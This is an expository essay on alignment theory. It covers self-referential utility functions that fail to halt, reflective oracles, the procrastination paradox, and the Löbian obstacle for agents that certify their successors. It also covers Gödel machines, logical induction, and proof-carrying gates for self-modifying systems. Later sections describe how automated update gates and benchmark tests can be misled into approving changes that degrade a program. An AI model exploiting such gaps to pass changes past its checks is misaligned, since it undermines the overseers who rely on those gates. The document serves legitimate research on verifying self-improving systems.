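Suppose a utility function u assigns a history the value 1 if the agent would next ask a human for help, and 0 otherwise. To compute this, u runs the agent's program on the history. But the agent chooses actions by comparing the utilities of the histories they lead to, so it calls u on a longer history. That call runs the agent again, which calls u again, and so on. Unless there is a last time step at which the calls stop, neither program ever returns.

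The same thing happens when two agents try to predict each other. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code, and each runs the other to predict its choice, both loop forever. A cleverer method of prediction would not help, because whatever the two choices are, one player would do better by switching. Even a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that answers every halting question about ordinary programs, is not enough, because it cannot in general predict a program that calls the same oracle.

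### Self-reference that halts

A program can use its own text and still halt. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that for every program g with two inputs, there is a program e such that for every x

e(x) = g(e, x)

where the e on the right is the text of the program. To construct e, let a be a program that takes a text y and an input x, writes out the text of "run y with y as its first input", and passes this text to g together with x. Now let e be the program "run a with a as its first input". When e runs, a writes out exactly the text of e and passes it to g.

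If g halts on every pair of inputs, then e halts on every input, because the extra steps only copy text. A theory T that contains IΣ1 and proves g total therefore also proves e total. For example, a utility function that subtracts a small penalty for every character of its own code is no harder to certify than one that subtracts a fixed number.

A program that can refer to its own text may fail to halt if it runs that text. Suppose g(y, x) runs y on x and adds 1. Then e(x) would have to equal e(x) + 1, so e never halts. The theorem still holds, but this g is not total, because it loops whenever y does.

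### Searching for a proof

A utility function could reason about the outcome instead of simulating the agent, by searching through all the proofs in T. It would return 1 if it found a proof of "this outcome is good" and 0 if it found a proof of the opposite. This search halts only if T proves one of the two. Suppose an outcome is good if the program G, which looks for contradictions in T, is total. If T is 1-consistent, it proves neither Tot(G) nor its negation, so the search never ends.

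Self-reference produces another such case. By the recursion theorem, there is a function that searches for proofs in T about its own value, returning 1 if it finds a proof that the value is 0, and 0 if it finds a proof that the value is 1. If it found either proof, it would return the opposite value, and T could prove that it did, which would make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the function never halts.

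Limiting the search to proofs of at most k symbols makes both functions total, since there are only finitely many such proofs. When the search finds nothing, the function returns a default value, say ½. But it now computes only whether a proof of at most k symbols exists. Raising k replaces the default with 1 or 0 for some outcomes, but never for those that T doesn't settle.

A limited proof search can also succeed where simulation would loop forever. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. Consider two functions, each of which returns 1 if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other returns 1, and returns 0 otherwise. If each ran the other instead, neither would halt. With limited searches both halt, and for large enough k both return 1. Roughly, T has a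 short proof that if there is a short proof that both return 1, then each function finds the proof it needs and both return 1. The bounded version of Löb's theorem turns this into a short proof that both return 1. Programs can cooperate on this basis in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

### Counting down the nested calls

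Another repair is to pass a level number with each call. A call at level n can only make calls at level n − 1, and a call at level 0 returns a default value without calling anything. Induction on n then shows that every call halts.

The repaired function no longer reports what the agent will do, only what it would do after n levels of simulation, and the answer need not settle down as n increases. In Matching Pennies, suppose that both players choose heads at level 0 and that at each higher level they play the best response to the other's choice one level down:

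| Level | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads |
| 1 | heads | tails |
| 2 | tails | tails |
| 3 | tails | heads |
| 4 | heads | heads |

The pattern then repeats, so the winner depends on an arbitrary choice of level.

IΣ1 can prove that these two players always halt, but it cannot prove this for every program with a falling level number. For example, Fₙ₊₁ in the fast-growing hierarchy calls only Fₙ, but IΣ1 cannot prove that a program that takes n and x and computes Fₙ(x) always halts.

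### Reflective oracles

The oracle that Fallenstein and colleagues propose answers questions about programs that call the oracle themselves. These programs may also flip coins. The oracle O takes a program M and a probability p. If M halts with probability 1 and always returns 0 or 1, O must behave as follows:

- If M returns 1 with probability above p, O returns 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, O returns 0.
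- If the probability is exactly p, O may return either answer at random.

An oracle that meets these conditions for all such programs at once is called reflective, and the paper proves that one exists. For example, a program M could call O(M, ½) and return the opposite answer. If O always returned 1, M would always return 0, so O should have returned 0. Always returning 0 would be wrong for the same reason. If O returns each answer half the time, M returns 1 with probability exactly ½, and the conditions allow O to answer at random in that case.

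An agent can use the oracle O to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities of their outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program E works out both outcomes and returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. The agent takes whichever action O(E, ½) returns. In one of the paper's examples, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If these payoffs have utilities 1 and 0.75, E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so O returns 0 and the agent takes the $20.

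If the environment contains other agents of this kind, E has to compute their actions. Each agent makes a single call to the oracle, so E does not start an endless series of simulations. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, for example, both players choose heads half the time.

This repair replaces a definite prediction with a comparison whose result may be random when the options are tied. An ordinary deterministic program cannot provide that randomness, since it would always give the same answer about M. For some finite sets of queries, a computer can still construct a suitable oracle. For n programs that query only one another, each calling the oracle at most B times, the paper converts the task into finding a Nash equilibrium of a game with n(2B + 1) players. *Limit-Computable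 Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses limit-computable reflective oracles, which a program can approach by repeatedly correcting its estimates. There is no guarantee that the program can determine how close its current estimate is, so an agent with a deadline may act on a wrong one.

A reflective oracle does not show that a utility function is total either. Fallenstein and colleagues represent the utility function as a lookup table and assume that the program for the environment halts with probability 1.

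### A circular certificate

Consider an endless history and a button that the agent may press at any time. Define

U_t = 1 if the agent presses the button at time t, and otherwise U_t = U_(t+1).

A program that follows this definition returns 1 as soon as it finds a button press. On the history z, in which the agent never presses the button, the program calls U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on forever. The equations do not determine a value for z either, because they only require U₀, U₁, U₂ and all the rest to be equal.

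It is tempting to argue that U₀ halts because U₁ does, U₁ halts because U₂ does, and so on. Each conditional is true, but nothing shows that any of these calls halts. A system that trusted all its own certificates would nevertheless prove that they do. The following derivation is an original application of Löb's theorem and not a published result. Suppose T proves this trust principle: "for every t, if T proves that U_t halts on z, then U_t halts on z". Let A be the statement that U_t halts on z for every t. T can then reason as follows:

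1. Suppose T proves A. Then for every t, T proves that U_(t+1) halts on z.
2. By the trust principle, U_(t+1) does halt on z for every t.
3. On z, U_t only has to call U_(t+1), so U_t halts too. This is A.

T has now proved "if T proves A, then A", so by Löb's theorem it proves A. But A is false. If T contains IΣ1, it also proves, by induction on the number of steps, that the program never halts on z, so T is inconsistent. Without the trust principle, the argument stops after its first step.

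### The procrastination paradox

The derivation used a history fixed in advance. If the history depends on the agent's decisions, an unsound proof that a failure cannot happen can cause that failure.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice again. It presses by default and waits only if it finds a proof in T that waiting is at least as good.

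Suppose T includes the trust principle for such proofs. The agent can then reason that if it waits now, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is at least as good. Either way, it concludes, the button eventually gets pressed, so it can wait now. The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

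In their formal version, pressing has utility 1, while waiting has the utility of whatever the agent does next. This has the same structure as U_t. If the agent always waits, the definition only sets the utility of waiting equal to itself.

An agent that reasons in ZFC has no such trust principle, so the argument for waiting fails and the agent presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the limit on self-trust is useful in this case, and that any attempt to remove it must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

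Switching to a new theory at every step does not necessarily avoid the paradox. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) discusses an infinite sequence of theories by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff in which each theory proves that everything the next one proves is true. The theories are all consistent but prove some false statements. *Vingean Reflection* reports that an agent of this type, known as Marcello's Waterfall, procrastinates forever because each version of the agent expects a later one to achieve the goal.

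Reflective oracles don't prevent the paradox either. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers an endless series of agents, each of which must press the button if the oracle assigns a probability below 1 to a later press. Suppose the probability that some agent from number 5 onwards presses were below 1. Then the probability for agent 6 onwards would also be below 1, so agent 5 would have to press, which contradicts the assumption. The oracle must therefore assign probability 1 to a later press at every step. No agent then has to press, and it is consistent for none of them to do so.

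In the comments on that post, one reader doubts that agents in real life could keep passing the task on forever. Another replies that people immediately see that someone has to press the button, so a theory that doesn't reach this conclusion fails to capture how people reason about infinite cases. A third attributes the error to a recursion with no base case. If the universe is finite, or if the agents pass on a quantity that cannot fall forever, someone eventually presses the button.

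An engineer can repair U_t simply by adding the missing base case. This means choosing a last time D and setting U_D to 1 if the agent presses the button at time D and 0 otherwise. IΣ1 can then prove that the program halts on every history. But the program now checks only whether the agent presses the button by time D, so a later press adds no utility.

### Why "is the button ever pressed?" is not computable

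Suppose a program u reads an endless history as a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and returns an exact whole number on every such sequence. Each run halts after reading finitely many bits. A compactness argument shows that a single limit on the number of bits read holds for all runs, so u has a deadline even if its designer didn't set one.

Call a finite string open if u can't finish using only the bits in that string. Any shorter beginning of an open string is also open. Suppose there were open strings of every length:

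1. Infinitely many open strings would begin with 0, or infinitely many with 1. Choose a first bit for which this is true.
2. Among the open strings with that first bit, infinitely many would continue with 0, or infinitely many with 1. Choose the second bit in the same way, and continue.
3. These choices produce an endless history that has only open strings as its beginnings, so u never halts on it.

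This contradicts the assumption that u always halts. So for some number N, no string of length N is open, and u never reads beyond the first N bits.

Now suppose u determined whether the agent ever presses the button, where a 1 in the history marks a press. On the history of all 0s, u would have to return "no" after reading at most N bits. It would then also return "no" for a history in which the first press comes at bit N + 1, which is wrong. So no total program can determine this correctly for every endless history.

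Compactness also makes certificates easier to find. If u is total on endless binary histories, a record of its runs on all 2ᴺ strings of length N proves that it is total, and even IΣ1 can verify this record. A total program whose inputs are whole numbers, however, may have no certificate in T. The record may be far too large to use (N = 300 gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings), so a short general proof is still valuable.

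The argument works only if the number of possible observations at each step is finite. If each observation can be any whole number, a program might read the first number, n, and then return the nth entry after it. This program always halts, but no single N limits how far it reads.

### Discounted sums

Many utility functions take real values, which a program can only approximate. Such a function is computable if a program can return a value within any given margin of error. A sum of rewards between 0 and 1 with weights 2⁻ᵗ, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, meets this condition if a total program computes each reward, because all the rewards after step n together add at most 2⁻ⁿ to the sum. Ten steps therefore fix the value to within 0.001. With weights proportional to 0.99ᵗ that add up to 1, the same precision takes 688 steps.

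An agent that approximates utilities may still be unable to choose between two actions. If their utilities are exactly equal, no approximation will show that either is higher, so an agent that waits for such a result will wait forever. It could instead accept any action whose utility it can show to be within 0.001 of the best.

A proof can sometimes settle the comparison exactly. Fallenstein and Soares restate "action a is at least as good as action b" as the claim that, for every pair of times m and n, the utility from a up to time m plus all the discount weight remaining after m is at least the utility from b up to time n. If the utilities and weights are computable rational numbers, a machine can check each pair, so a finite search would find a counterexample if the claim were false. Establishing that the claim is true requires a proof.

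Discounting also makes the button goal computable. Suppose a first press at time t is worth 2⁻ᵗ and never pressing is worth 0. After n steps without a press, the value is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so a program can approximate it. Each step of delay halves the value of pressing, so the agent has a reason not to wait. However, a press at time 30 is then worth less than a billionth more than never pressing. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* raises a similar doubt about whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts for some number of steps and then dies could ever be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Anyone who thinks it could not, however many steps it lasts, has a preference that no discounted sum can express.

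### Expected utilities that do not converge

Even if a utility function halts on every outcome, its expected value may not exist. For example, if outcome n has probability 2⁻ⁿ and utility 2ⁿ, each outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, and the sum grows without limit.

De Blanc showed that an unbounded computable utility function causes the same problem for an agent that considers every computable environment. The proof uses a function B(j), similar to the busy beaver function. B(j) is the largest number that any of the programs numbered up to j returns on a fixed input, ignoring those that don't halt.

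No total computable function stays above B from some point on. If one did, adding a large enough constant would give a total computable function F that is always above B. By the recursion theorem, some program, with number p, ignores its input and returns F(p). This program halts even though it refers to its own number, because F is total. So B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts F being always above B.

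Since the utility function is unbounded and computable, one can turn the program that returns B(j) into an environment whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value. The agent's probabilities have a computable lower bound, which limits how improbable this environment can be. Because B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, the product of utility and probability is at least 1 in absolute value for infinitely many environments, so the sum cannot converge.

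*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* extends the result to policies that produce an endless sequence of observations, and suggests several ways to make expected utility converge. The simplest is to use a bounded utility function. An agent could also consider fewer environments, or assign utility to something other than its own observations. Even an uncomputable utility function can work. For example, if the utility of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, then utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility.

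A computable utility function on histories made of bits is always bounded. By the compactness argument, the first N bits of any history determine its utility to within 1, for some fixed N, and there are only 2ᴺ strings of that length. So de Blanc's result affects computable utility functions only when there are infinitely many possible observations at a single step.

### Whether utility functions need to be computable

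Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* develops a computable version of a foundational theorem of decision theory, which represents rational preferences by a utility function. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski argues against the view that an agent's utility must be a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the world. This view excludes an agent that gets 10 for pressing a button at any time and −10 for never pressing it, although that preference seems easy to understand.

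Demski prefers Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, which assigns values to events, such as "I wait today", without assuming that complete descriptions of the world exist. To be consistent, the value of an event that can happen in two mutually exclusive ways must be the average of their values, weighted by probability. An agent then only needs to compute and update expected values, and never has to score an endless history.

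Suppose an agent assigns probability ½ to never pressing the button and probability 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ to first pressing it at time t, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. After n steps without a press, the probability of an eventual press is 1/(2ⁿ + 1). The agent's expected utility is 0 at the start and about −9.98 after ten steps without a press. A simple total program computes these values, even though no total program computes the utility of every endless history.

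Demski does not claim that this resolves the procrastination paradox. He prefers logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them so that they are not too easy to exploit through bets. If delay brings some benefit, an agent that uses logical induction could still wait forever while expecting to stop. The method does not guarantee that the agent will reach correct beliefs about uncomputable questions, such as whether a program halts. Demski compares the agent's belief that it will stop to non-standard numbers, because both are coherent.

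A reviewer of the post replies that expected values can be uncomputable too. Suppose the environment picks a random program at the start, and someone presses the button at step n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The probability of each finite history is computable. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, given how much remains unknown about computable ones. In the discussion, the reviewer adds that a discontinuous utility function may have no best policy.

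Demski answers that he wants to allow every coherent preference, so as not to exclude some that people have. He adds that an agent could try to limit its losses instead of finding the best policy. His proposal still requires a halting proof, because the agent runs a program that computes expected values. IΣ1 can prove that the program for 1/(2ⁿ + 1) halts on every input. In the reviewer's environment, a program that tries to compute the expected value to any desired accuracy must sometimes fail to halt or return a wrong answer.

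## Agents that certify the reward functions of their successors

An agent may build a successor, either a separate program or a new version of itself, and let the successor choose its own reward function. Suppose that both reason in a theory T that contains IΣ1, and that the successor adopts a reward function only if its checker accepts a certificate that the function is total. The parent cannot check the function directly, because the successor will choose it later. Before switching the successor on, the parent therefore tries to prove that any function the successor adopts will be total.

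Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this kind of problem in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent can approve a successor built like itself, so the same design repeats from one generation to the next.

### The Löbian obstacle

As before, □A means "T proves A". Let Adopts(e) mean "there are circumstances in which the successor adopts e". The parent can try to reason as follows:

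1. The successor's code shows that it adopts only certified functions. So T proves, for every program e, Adopts(e) → □Tot(e).
2. The parent wants to prove, for every e, Adopts(e) → Tot(e).
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs □Tot(e) → Tot(e) for every e.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular e only if it already proves Tot(e).

The parent cannot complete step 3, even though it would accept the same certificates as the successor. This is the Löbian obstacle. If the parent knew that the successor would choose among three particular functions, it could avoid the obstacle by certifying each one in advance. But if the successor may adopt any function with a valid certificate, the parent must prove what amounts to the blanket guarantee for T, which no consistent T can prove.

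Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents face the same difficulty with actions. Each agent takes an action only if it has a proof that the action achieves its goal. The parent can prove that its successor will have such a proof for every action it takes, but cannot conclude from this that those actions will achieve the goal.

The obstacle affects even an assistant that only proves theorems. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine whose assistant reports that it has proved a sentence but doesn't send the proof. If the sentence is Tot(e), the machine knows that T proves Tot(e), but it cannot conclude Tot(e) without fetching the proof and checking every line. The designer can fix this by letting the machine run e if it proves either Tot(e) or "T proves Tot(e)". This is safe if T is 1-consistent. If T were U (PA plus "PA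 is inconsistent"), the machine would run any program, because U proves its own inconsistency.

Weaver points out that this change of rule is not enough when the successor acts independently. The parent then has to vouch in advance for every judgement the successor might make.

### Giving each successor a weaker theory

One response is to let the parent reason in a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom that every function certified in Tₙ is total. An agent that uses T₁₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈, and so on. After ten generations the agents use PA and can only approve successors that use still weaker theories.

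The drawback is that each generation can certify fewer functions than the one before. For example, T₁ can certify a program for F_ε0 but PA cannot, so a successor that uses PA might have to reject a reward function that its parent uses. This matters fairly little for totality, since few useful reward functions grow that fast. The limit on the number of generations is harder to avoid. A parent that uses all the theories Tₙ together can choose a successor with any n, say a billion, but the number of generations after that is still finite.

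A fallback policy doesn't remove the problem. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) considers agents that depart from a default policy only if they can prove that another action has at least as much expected utility. Here, the default might be to keep using S, the program that adds up a list of scores. The parent can approve a successor if it can prove that the successor follows the same rule, that the successor's default is at least as good as its own, and that the successor's theory is right about the relevant statements. This last condition is a reflection principle, so the successor still can't use T itself. The paper also allows for some chance that installing the successor fails, for instance because of a cosmic ray.

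Weaver proposes adding a predicate for "assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The axioms allow the step from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse. The extended theory can prove that everything it proves is assertible, and the designer lets the agent act on "A is assertible" just as it would on A. If the original axioms are true, the theory never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. But an agent that starts from U can prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, so the predicate doesn't protect an agent whose axioms are bad.

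For successors that act, Weaver adds an endless decreasing series of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, and so on. The first agent needs a proof that its goal is "assertibly assertibly … achieved", with "assertibly" repeated κ₁ times, its successor needs κ₂ repetitions, and so on. Any finite part of this series can consist of ordinary natural numbers, so the axioms are consistent if the original theory is. But natural numbers can't decrease forever, so the whole series exists only among non-standard numbers. Weaver acknowledges this and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

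### Model polymorphism

Model polymorphism replaces the countdown with a variable, so every generation can use the same axioms. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements model polymorphism in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which can quantify over functions and sets as well as individual objects.

They begin with a formal copy of HOL inside HOL. Call the copy inner HOL and the logic in which they reason about it outer HOL. For a given sentence φ, they prove "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ" in three stages:

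1. They assume that a sufficiently large collection exists and use it to build a model of inner HOL.
2. Earlier work proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this one.
3. A program constructs a proof that φ means the same thing in the model as it does outside, so φ itself is true.

The first stage assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size too large to reach by taking the power set of a smaller set (the set of all its subsets) or the union of fewer than that many smaller sets. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a cardinal exists. Fallenstein and Kumar note that the assumption is stronger than a model of HOL requires.

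The resulting reflection principle is asymmetric. Outer HOL assumes an inaccessible cardinal, but the inner HOL proofs it justifies trusting cannot assume one. To justify trusting proofs that assume one inaccessible cardinal, outer HOL must assume two. In general, assuming n + 1 inaccessible cardinals justifies trusting proofs that assume n, so the number falls by one at each level, forming another descending chain.

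To avoid fixing n, let LCA(t) be the assumption that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, and let Safe(t, v) mean that system v and its descendants behave safely through t updates. Fallenstein and Kumar use the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. For an agent, "safely" could mean that every reward function adopted is total. The current system, v₀, installs a new version v only if it receives a proof of this statement:

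For every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v).

Suppose LCA(t + 1). Then HOL has a model in which LCA(t) is true. The proof about v is valid, so Safe(t, v) is true in the model and therefore also outside it. This applies to every v that v₀ might install, so v₀ and its descendants are safe through t + 1 updates. Together with a direct proof of Safe(0, v₀), this shows that for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v₀). v₀ requires the same kind of statement of its successors, so a successor can keep the same rule.

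A partial reward function would have to appear after some finite number of updates, so a proof that covers every t covers an endless series of successors. However, the conclusion is always conditional on LCA(t), and removing that condition requires accepting LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar show that LCA(t) holds for every t in some model if ZFC holds together with a Mahlo cardinal, which has as many inaccessible cardinals below it as it has members. Set theorists often use this assumption, but it is far stronger than needed to trust HOL's certificates of totality, which requires only the 1-consistency of HOL.

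### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003 as a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It contains explicit axioms about its hardware, initial software, environment and utility function. One part of the program interacts with the world while another searches systematically for proofs. If the search finds a proof that a particular rewrite would give higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the search itself.

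If the axioms are true, every rewrite that the machine makes is an improvement by its own measure. The machine can prove that some changes, such as replacing a subroutine with a faster one that returns the same values, are beneficial without relying on a reflection principle. But if the benefit of a rewrite comes from later rewrites that the new version will make, the machine can count on that benefit only by inferring that a later rewrite helps from the fact that the axioms prove it helps. Löb's theorem blocks that inference.

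Requiring proofs also makes the machine conservative. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automated gates that decide whether an agent should accept an update. In the paper, a program scores 1 if it returns 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. An update is an improvement only if the old program scores 0, and showing this may require showing that the old program never halts. No program can list all the improvements, but a program can list all the updates that a fixed proof checker would accept. So a gate with a sound checker, which never accepts a change for the worse, misses infinitely many improvements, just as a 1-consistent T leaves some total reward functions without a certificate.

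Moser and colleagues also prove that a gate that always halts cannot, in general, find even one improvement among the proposals it receives. They construct a source of proposals in which the only possible improvement is a program that runs the gate. The program returns 0 if the gate selects it and 1 if it doesn't, so it is an improvement only if the gate passes it over. The gate must therefore either select a proposal that isn't an improvement or miss one that is.

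The construction fails if the gate measures only what programs do within a fixed number of steps. A gate that runs each of a finite number of proposals for that many steps takes more steps than any one proposal is allowed, so a proposal that tries to run the gate runs out of time. The gate can then find an improvement whenever the proposals include one, but only in the time-limited score.

### Calibrated belief instead of proof

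An agent could accept a successor as probably reliable, without demanding a proof. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a way to assign such probabilities in their 2016 paper *Logical Induction*. A logical inductor is a program that gives every sentence a probability and revises it at each step. One can think of the probabilities as prices in a market where a sentence pays 1 if it is true. By definition, no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

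Several theorems follow for a consistent theory T. In each of them, a polynomial-time program produces the list of cases:

- If T proves that every program on a list is total, the inductor's probability at step n that the nth program is total tends to 1. This is true even if the proofs are far too long to find by step n.
- If every program on a list halts on its given input, the probability at step n that the nth one halts tends to 1, however long the runs are.
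- If none of them halts, the probability at step n that the nth one halts within f(n) steps tends to 0, for any computable function f.

If a theory T proves neither a sentence A nor its negation, the probability that a logical inductor over T assigns to A approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. An example with PA as T is the program that counts the steps of a Goodstein sequence. The inductor's probability at step n that the program halts on input n tends to 1, but its probability that the program halts on every input tends to a limit below 1.

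Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors have a form of self-trust. Roughly, conditional on its later version giving A a probability above p, a logical inductor now gives A a probability of at least about p. This resembles the step that the parent could not take in T. It avoids Löb's theorem because it concerns probabilities and is only approximate.

All of these guarantees hold only in the limit. They don't bound the number of steps before the probabilities become accurate, so the probabilities may still be inaccurate for the first thousand successors an agent builds. Even with well-calibrated probabilities, a successor that adopts functions with a 99% probability of being total would on average adopt about ten partial ones in every thousand.

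*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but Armstrong did not prove that such agents tile. The paper sketches some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, including some that use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations.

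Replacing proof with belief does not always avoid the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they contain self-referential sentences, because they satisfy the same three conditions that lead to Löb's theorem for provability. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this, but an agent using either one still can't treat "I believe A" as equivalent to "T proves A", because provability in T satisfies the three conditions.

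### Changes that must carry proofs

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes a general three-part design for systems that modify themselves. The substrate is the system that changes, such as an interpreter (a program that runs other programs). The proposer suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. The gate is a small, trusted program that checks the evidence and admits or refuses the change. The proposer can be a person, a search procedure or a language model, and nobody has to trust it, because a bad proposal will not have valid evidence.

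One implementation is built on a tower of interpreters, in which each level runs the programs of the level below. A program can change how the interpreter applies a function to its arguments. The gate requires a Lean proof that the changed interpreter is a conservative extension of the original, meaning it preserves the existing behaviour and only adds to it.

In an example Amin gives, the gate accepts a change that lets a number act as a function that multiplies its arguments, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) is still 3. The gate rejects a change that doubles every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then evaluate to 6, so there is no proof that the change is a conservative extension.

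Conservative extension protects existing programs but not new ones. If the admitted change had made (2 3 4) run forever, every program that used to return a value would still return it, but a reward function written later could use the new feature and never halt. To prevent this, the gate would also have to require a certificate of totality for each new reward function.

In Amin's tower, the policy that a gate enforces can change only with the approval of the gate one level up. The kernel that checks the Lean proofs is trusted throughout. Löb's theorem still applies to this arrangement. For example, proving that a new policy of admitting any reward function with a certificate in T admits only total functions requires the blanket guarantee for T, so the gate above must accept proofs in a stronger theory. Amin lists as open questions the proof theory of repeated reflection and which substrates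 and gates are incompatible.

### Successors that write in a total language

If the parent only needs to guarantee totality, it can avoid the obstacle without these techniques by requiring successors to write their reward functions in P, the small language for primitive recursive functions. PA proves that every program in P is total, so the parent only has to prove that the successor adopts no reward function outside P. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the successor checks only the grammar of e, and the argument never goes from "T proves Tot(e)" to Tot(e).

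The agents can also pass the rule on to their successors. Suppose that each agent builds only successors that have an exact copy of the code enforcing the rule, and that nothing else in an agent can bypass this code. PA then proves by induction that every generation adopts only total reward functions. All the agents can reason in PA, so later generations are no weaker than earlier ones. Successors could use certificates in IΣ1 instead of writing in P, since PA proves the blanket guarantee for IΣ1.

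This leaves much unproved about the successor. Its reward function may still reward the wrong outcomes, and the successor might use the function inside a planning program that never halts. It might also draw false conclusions about the world, or ignore the reward function when choosing actions. Restricting the language of the reward function does not help the parent know that the successor will act only on true beliefs, or that its actions will achieve some goal. If the successor relies on proofs in T for these things, the parent faces the Löbian obstacle again.

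### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Researchers who take the obstacle seriously have in mind agents that modify themselves many times. If each change independently has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a serious error, a million changes have about a 63% chance of introducing at least one. These researchers argue that only formal proofs could make the error rate low enough. An agent that demands such proofs before every change will face the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem as soon as it tries to approve a successor with the same standards.

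The opposing view is that designers can keep the proof checker fixed and let everything else change. Fallenstein and Kumar describe a simple version, in which each update must come with a proof that the new version is safe until the next update. The update must also leave the mechanism for replacing versions, including the proof checker, unchanged. Someone then has to establish only once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that their conclusions are true. Weaver similarly suggests limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. The system could still become far more capable under such a rule, because it could improve its methods for finding proofs and plans.

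A fixed checker is enough for totality. If T is 1-consistent and the checker works correctly, every function it accepts is total, whether or not any agent in the series can prove this. The Löbian obstacle limits what the parent can prove about its successor, but does not make the successor's functions any less likely to halt. It prevents an agent from building a successor only if the agent's rules require such a proof.

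If the checker is permanently fixed, an error in it will affect every later generation, and the system can't adopt stronger axioms to certify total programs that it can't prove total with its current ones. The limit on axioms matters only to the extent that the designers want the system to improve its own standards of proof. A designer who wants only reward functions that halt has little reason to allow such improvement.

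Current self-improving systems mostly avoid the obstacle because they don't use proofs to approve changes. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code and uses external benchmarks to judge the results.

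Such tests can approve a series of changes that makes a program partial. Moser and colleagues give an example, applied here to ten tasks with a time limit on each. The first version solves all ten, but too slowly to meet the limit. Each update makes the program solve one more task quickly and fail at another that it used to solve slowly. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program would eventually solve has fallen from 10 to 5. In their version the program returns a wrong answer on the lost tasks, but the scores would be the same if it looped forever on them. The gate would then have approved five changes, each of which made the program loop on another input. Retesting the old and new versions with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, and they recommend doing this from time to time. They leave open how quickly such losses can build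 up if the source of the proposals adapts to the retest schedule.

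## Proof checkers that have been verified, and in which theory

An agent that relies on certificates also relies on its checker. The checker is a program, so it can have bugs. It might accept an invalid certificate, or loop forever on an unusual one. Researchers have verified several proof checkers to rule out such errors, sometimes using the checker's own logic. People who call a checker "self-verifying" may mean that a theory T proves any of four claims about a checker K for T:

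1. K halts on every input.
2. K implements the rules of T, so it accepts only texts that really are proofs in T.
3. K adds no theorems. Whenever it accepts a proof of a sentence, an older checker would accept some proof of the same sentence.
4. The rules of T are sound, so everything they derive is true.

A checker can halt, implement its rules correctly and accept only theorems of its theory even if that theory is inconsistent. For example, a correct checker for PA with the added axiom 0 = 1 accepts halting certificates for programs that loop forever. T can therefore often prove these three properties of its own checker without proving its own consistency.

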